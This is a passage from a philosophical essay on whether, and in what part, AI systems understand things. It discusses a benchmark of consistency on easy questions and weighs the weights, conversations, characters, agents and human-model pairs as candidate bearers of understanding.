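These results don't contradict the Othello results either. All these networks were small and trained for a single task, and whether such a network develops a coherent internal model seems to depend on the task and the training data. A general-purpose model may have a coherent internal model of one subject and a fragmented one of another.

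### Right every time

A lasting capacity should appear consistently, and researchers can test for this without examining a model's internals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests whether current models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions in a family share the same underlying logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four for each question.

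The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict test.

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try. If its errors are independent, the chance of five right answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. This matches the strict score only by coincidence, because the exam requires 16 right answers. The table shows the scores that requirement would produce under different patterns of error.

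| Where the errors fall, if 3% of tries are wrong | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, independently | 0.97¹⁶, or about 61% |
| Always on the same questions, with no more than one in any family | 1 − 4 × 0.03, or 88% |
| Always on the same families, on all four questions | 97% |
| Observed average for the five best models | 85.8% |

The observed score is far above 61%, so the errors cluster rather than occurring independently. But each of the five best models solved every family at least once in several attempts.

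OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. By Faisal's figures, it was right on 97.8% of single tries and answered 92.4% of families perfectly, so it had trouble with roughly ten families. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered only about 70% of families perfectly. If all its errors fell in those ten families, it was still right about 71% of the time there. It may have nearly always failed one question in each of these families, or it may have failed all four now and then. Comparing repeated tries at a single question with the results for its whole family would distinguish these two possibilities.

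The pattern of a model's errors matters for the dispute. Errors scattered at random would suggest that the model has a capacity for every question but exercises it imperfectly. Because the weights and the question are the same on every try, the obvious source of variation is the software's partly random choice of each token. Errors that always fell on the same families of tasks would suggest a lasting inability to do those tasks. If the model reliably solved three versions of a task and failed the fourth, its success would depend on the wording or layout. This is closest to what a process theorist expects, but a property theorist can accept it too, because a model that fails the same version every time has a lasting weakness with it.

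Inconsistency also doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Each original question was included only if at least three of four people answered it correctly, and these people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time, but nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand counting.

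Many of the models' errors may have little to do with understanding, since a person who misreads a distant neon sign can still understand a question about its third letter. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, only 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Models misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and extra time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

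The exam also overrepresents easy questions that earlier models got wrong. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. Current models are probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions than these scores suggest.

A process theorist can still say that each success happens in a particular run, and that the 97% success rate merely summarises many runs. The property theorist will reply that the rate needs explaining. A loaded die that lands on six half the time has a lasting bias because of how its mass is distributed, even though nobody can predict the next throw. Similarly, the model's weights explain why its success rate on the same questions will be about the same next week.

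Every question in the exam starts from a blank context, so the exam can't detect understanding that develops over a conversation. Researchers could test for this by asking the same question about falling stones after several conversations, including one that worked through the idea of average speed and one that drifted to football. If the model did much better after the first, they could use probes and interventions to find out what that conversation had added to its activations, and whether the same weights would produce it again in a conversation with another student.

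## Which part of an AI system would have the understanding?

A conversation about average speed might make a model better at questions about falling stones, but only in that conversation. The weights would not change, and neither would the answers other users get. Someone who says "the model understands average speed now" therefore has to say what she means by "the model".

The bearer of understanding is the thing that understands. When a mathematician understands calculus, the bearer is the mathematician, and people seldom look for a more specific answer. Property theorists need a bearer for AI systems too, because a property is always a property of something. Process theorists suspect there isn't one, and their view doesn't require one, because a process such as snowing can occur without belonging to anything.

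The philosopher Jonathan Birch has raised a similar doubt about chatbots, although his subject is consciousness and he isn't defending process philosophy. As the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes him, a conversation with ten exchanges might run in ten data centres, with one step in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Anyone who was there throughout would have to jump between them at lightning speed. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. If a doctor promised to leave his successor a full transcript, no patient would accept that this meant always having the *same* doctor.

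### Four levels of system

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can ask whether a system understands something. A base system is a general technique, such as neural networks. Asking whether language models in general understand language is like asking whether humans as a species do. A trained system is a particular model after training, comparable to the graduates of a certain language school. An embedded system is a trained system that can also draw on resources such as the internet or a person's instructions, like graduates with pencil and paper. A distributed system is a group of models, people or resources, which may understand something even if no single member does. Their human parallel is asking whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

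A base system is a poor choice for the part that has the understanding, because a network with random weights belongs to the same base system as a trained one and can't explain anything. Most of the candidates fit one of the other levels, though a forward pass and a character fit only loosely.

| Candidate | Level | What persists | What changes | What an attribution would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
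| The weights | Trained | All of them, until developers retrain the model | Nothing during use | Success with a topic across many conversations |
| One forward pass | Trained, for a single step | Only some numbers that later passes use | The activations | The choice of one token |
| One conversation | Embedded | The text so far, while someone keeps it | The text grows with each message | Success that depends on something said earlier |
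| A character | Trained or embedded | A recognisable manner and set of values | It can drift or suddenly switch | What the system volunteers, prefers or refuses |
| An agent with tools and notes | Embedded | The weights, notes and files | The notes and files | Success on long tasks and from one conversation to the next |
| A human and a model | Distributed | The human's memory, the weights and any saved text | The human and the text | Results that neither would reach alone |

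### Models and the machines that run them

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three reasons for ruling out the model: it is an abstract function that might never run on any machine; it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to seems to; and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

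These are good reasons to deny that we converse with a set of weights, but they count for less when the question is what understands free fall. A model can play a cheerful teacher in one conversation and a sulky pirate in another, and still give 44.1 metres in both as the distance a stone falls in three seconds. It has no single personality, but its grasp of this topic is the same in both conversations. A property theorist can avoid the remaining objection, that the model is abstract, by attributing the understanding to the installed model, meaning the weights together with the software and hardware that can run them. In Kenny's terms, the installed model then has the ability, and the weights are the vehicle of that ability.

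Chalmers's question is hard to answer in terms of hardware because one chip may process many people's conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between data centres. This is much less of a problem for attributing understanding, since ten data centres with the same weights are ten systems that can explain free fall, just as ten physics teachers are ten people who can.

### From one pass to a whole conversation

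Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, proposes a unit far smaller than a conversation, the pairing of a context with the weights that produce a given token. In principle, software could switch between two models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, at every token. Congdon strongly expects that the reply would still be coherent, though the blog post reports no test. If so, no single model is the source of the reply, and this pairing is the only real unit.

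A forward pass is an odd candidate for the thing that understands, however, because no single pass contains a whole explanation. The pass that produces "44" may well exercise an understanding of free fall, but that understanding would belong to whatever carries out the pass, not to the pass itself.

Successive passes also share more than the text. Beckmann and Butlin explain that during each pass the model computes numbers that later passes can look up. In the model Llama 3 70B, the pass at the 101st token draws on

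8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links to earlier ones, because each of 80 layers has 8 sets of links to each of the 100 earlier tokens. Every link carries 128 numbers. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written a word of its line, and it steered the choice of words until the line ended in "starving rabbit". Birch had said that only a textual record connects the steps of a conversation, and this is fairly strong evidence that he was wrong.

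It doesn't fully answer Birch's example of the doctors, since a move to another data centre usually leaves those numbers behind. But the new machine can rebuild them almost exactly from the same text and weights. Keeling and Street (2026) point out in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the second doctor in the example has a different mind from the first. If he were a functional duplicate with identical memories, the promise of the same doctor would sound much less silly.

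The story fits better when a service switches to a different model halfway through a conversation. The new model might plan another rhyme and finish with "a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind, if there are minds here at all, has taken over. Chalmers thinks the same interlocutor continues, because he defines a thread as a series of steps that each inherit the conversation so far from the step before. He compares it to the shopping cart on a website, which remains one cart even though servers around the world maintain it.

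A cart only has to hold the same items, but a conversation also depends on the model that answers. If the new model is much weaker, like the school's replacement tutor, the conversation continues, but the next answer may be bad. So even if Chalmers is right about whom we are talking to, a thread can survive without still understanding what it did before.

### Characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't commit to one part in advance. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. So at the start there may be no definite character that could understand anything.

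Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what a model's word "I" refers to. When a model writes that a conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond that conversation, because any improvement would come from later training. When it writes that it was speaking figuratively a moment ago, "I" can only refer to something within the conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose between these uses.

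Keeling and Street make the bolder claim that the characters people meet in conversations with language models plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions, though not necessarily consciousness. They apply Dennett's test for real patterns. A user can often predict a chatbot's next reply by considering what the character believes and wants, whereas nobody could predict it by tracing circuits.

Wilson, the volleyball in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't meet this standard. Chuck, a castaway, paints a face on the ball and confides in it, but physics explains everything the ball does. If Chuck's brother joined him and they separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed moods, they would have no reason to agree. By contrast, two users of a chatbot can each test a hypothesis about its character against its replies, and they will correct their hypotheses in the same way.

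Characters in human games are harder to exclude. Suppose Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons, and her friend Callum predicts the Queen's moves from the Queen's wish to keep order at court. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's mind explains everything the Queen does, as well as what happens when Roberta stops playing the part to argue about the rules. They therefore see no need for a third mind besides Roberta's and Callum's.

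Keeling and Street think nobody corresponds to Roberta in a chatbot. Several models may together produce one character, and outside the format of a dialogue a trained model can produce text that makes no psychological sense, so the character isn't nested inside another mind. It arises between the user and the model, each of which models the other, and it can survive a change of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man hands on to the next.

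The argument depends on Dennett's standard, as they acknowledge, and it works better for desires than for understanding. Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval scholar who believes that heavy stones fall faster. The scholar says that a ten-kilogram stone will land well before a one-kilogram stone, and maintains this through a dozen questions. When the user says "drop the act", the model immediately explains that the two stones land at almost the same time. So something other than the scholar understood free fall all along. In this respect the model is quite like Roberta, even if it has no unified psychology.

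Keeling and Street could reply that the model's usual character, the helpful assistant, was playing the scholar. Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas, and the evidence they report is mixed. In one study, a model's internal representations of truth stayed largely intact when it played historical figures. In another, the direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones depended on the current persona. Researchers may therefore have to check topic by topic whether a model's personas share an understanding, though it would be surprising if a model had to learn about free fall again for each persona.

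Within a conversation, a character seems to persist partly through stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin altered only the stored activations for a model's own earlier replies in a conversation where it had come to present itself as conscious. When they asked the model who it was, it described itself as a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and as a language model all ten times after it. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a character can change while the text and weights stay the same.

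### Agents and partnerships

An AI agent designing a fairground drop tower might work for several days, running programs and saving notes. The notes let it resume where it stopped the day before, so they are part of the system that holds what it has learned about this tower. A calculator contributes less, because without one the agent would make more arithmetic errors but would still know which calculation gives the braking distance.

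Agents that work alone are hard to reconcile with Keeling and Street's view that a character's mind exists only in an exchange with a user or another model. An agent that spends the night debugging code receives error messages but has no such partner. Yet an engineer can predict its next step just as well by considering what it believes about the bug.

Chen and colleagues allow two descriptions of a person who helps a model. She can count as a resource for the model, which makes the model an embedded system, or as part of a larger unit that does the understanding. The second description explains more when the person and the model each supply something the other lacks. Suppose a theatre director and a model can plan a stunt together, but neither could alone. The director knows that a dummy's fall should last a second and a half, and the model works out that this takes a drop of about 11 metres.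 If the director only copied out a plan the model had produced, attributing the understanding to the pair would add nothing.

*Cognitive Trajectory Modeling* (Davis, 2026) offers a way to measure such partnerships. An observer codes each moment of a session as exploring (+1), committing to something (−1) or waiting (0), and keeps a running total. The codes +1, +1, 0, −1 give a curve with the values 1, 2, 2, 1. Davis regards the pattern as a feature of the interaction, not of either party alone, and that seems right. But a director and a model could explore widely, commit firmly and agree on the wrong height, so the curve doesn't show that they understood anything.

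### Two conversations and a new notation

Suppose Ana and Ben are using the same model at the same moment. Ana invents a notation in which a↓b means the distance in metres that a dropped stone falls between a seconds and b seconds after its release. In other words,

a↓b = 4.9 × (b² − a²)

so 1↓3 is 4.9 × 8, or 39.2. She explains this in one sentence. The model then correctly gives 24.5 for 2↓3 and, when she asks it to simplify 1↓2 + 2↓3, writes 1↓3 without working out either distance. Ben is asking for a soup recipe. If he typed "2↓3", the model would have to guess what he meant.

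The weights can't be what understands the notation, because they are the same in both conversations, though they do explain why one sentence was enough to teach it. The hardware has the same problem, since a single chip may be working on both conversations at once. Some forward passes in Ana's conversation use the definition, but none is running while she thinks about her next question, and it would be strange to say that the understanding is gone until the next pass runs.

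Ana's conversation is the best candidate for what understands her notation. It combines the installed model with a text that contains the definition, and it lasts from one message to the next. If her software saves the definition as a note and inserts it into later conversations, a larger system has the understanding and will outlast this conversation. Ana and the model together also understand the notation, but she invented it, so crediting the pair hides the fact that the model had to learn it.

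The character is a less certain candidate. For Keeling and Street, each character belongs to its own conversation, so Ana's understands the notation and Ben's doesn't. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that one persona is present wherever the model adopts it. On that view, Ana and Ben are talking to the same helpful assistant, which both understands ↓ and doesn't. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case, in which two users tell the same persona conflicting things. They answer that such a mind would have branches, whose beliefs could differ as a person's do from one year to another. This is coherent, but we would still need to know which branch the assistant is on to predict what it will make of "2↓3".

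Suppose Ana deletes the conversation, and no copy or note remains. This erases the definition and the stored activations but leaves the weights unchanged. Ana still understands her notation, but nothing in the AI system does. Saying that the model has forgotten it would be misleading, because the understanding belonged to the conversation, which no longer exists.

If she had kept a copy and pasted it into a new conversation, the model would have rebuilt nearly the same activations and answered as before. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this could be described as the old bearer returning or as a new one starting with the same history. Which description one chooses makes no difference to whether something understands ↓. A character can also return without a copy. They imagine a user who has grown attached to a persona called Aura, loses his account and coaxes the same model back into being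 Aura. He might fairly say he had recovered her, at least to some extent, because the weights still make that persona available. But if he had taught the old Aura a private notation, the new one wouldn't know it.

So the right bearer of understanding depends on what is understood. For free fall it is the installed model, and for Ana's notation it is her conversation. Ana could tell Ben that the assistant understands ↓, and Ben could try it on his phone and tell her that it doesn't. Both would be right, because they would mean different bearers.

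### Does an idle model understand anything?

A model can be idle for a fraction of a second between two tokens, for an hour between two messages, or for as long as nobody uses it. Shanahan notes that software could suspend a model after any token, for any length of time, without affecting what it writes next. Nobody could pause a human brain this way, and even a sleeping brain is full of electrical activity. The comparison with the sleeping mathematician is imperfect because an idle model may be doing nothing at all.

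If understanding existed only during computation, Ana's conversation would lose its understanding of ↓ whenever the chips switched to Ben's conversation about soup, and regain it a moment later. These interruptions wouldn't affect anything the model wrote, which is a good reason not to believe in them. A process theorist could more plausibly say that Ana's conversation is a process with pauses, like a game of chess by post, which is still going on while both players wait for a letter. But this doesn't explain how the model could understand free fall when nobody is using it, because then no conversation is under way.

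Keeling and Street say that a character latent in the weights is a "merely potential" mind, which becomes actual when it appears in a conversation. For understanding, "potential" is too broad, because it covers both being able to learn something and having learned it but not using it, which Aristotle distinguished. An idle model could learn Ana's notation, but it has already learned about free fall and needs only a question to use what it has learned. In that sense, an installed model understands free fall even when nobody is using it.

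A disk in a drawer, by contrast, does not respond to questions. A key in a drawer can still open its lock, but the disk is more like a locksmith's record of the key's shape. It stores what a machine would need to understand free fall. A property theorist who says that the *model* understands free fall throughout its year in the drawer has returned to attributing understanding to the abstract model, so Chalmers's first objection applies again.

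### Teams and rivers

Property theorists can reply that many properties have vague or multiple bearers. A football team may understand its opponents' tactics even if nobody can say whether the analyst or the injured captain belongs to the team. The Thames is deeper at Greenwich than at Oxford, even though no sharp line separates the river from the sea. People also switch from one bearer to another without noticing, as when they say that a goalkeeper is tall and her club is top of the league.

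This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that there is no understanding because it has no single obvious bearer. Shanahan holds that every candidate for a model's self "dissolves upon close examination", including the hardware, the weights and the individual conversation. But he adds that many philosophers, such as David Hume, reached a similar conclusion about human selves. If the mathematician can understand calculus without a self that survives such scrutiny, a model's lack of one doesn't show that it understands nothing. Shanahan need not disagree, since he is writing about selfhood and consciousness, and he thinks everyday talk of "I" can continue as before.

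A process theorist will say that this reply concedes her point, because the property theorist was looking for a thing that has understanding and has identified a process instead. Rivers have been the standard example of a process since Heraclitus, and a team lasts for a century only because players keep joining and leaving. Chalmers's thread is only a series of processing steps.

For Ana's notation, this is largely correct, and a property theorist who insists that every bearer must be a thing is wrong. But a process can have lasting properties. A river is a process, yet its depth is not, and Ana's conversation can likewise keep a property while she is at lunch and no computation is taking place. The process theorist gains less in the case of free fall, because an installed model can sit unchanged for weeks and still be ready to answer. The process theorist's case is strongest for what a model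 learns in use, because identifying which bearer understands ↓ requires telling part of its history, including who explained the notation and in which conversation.
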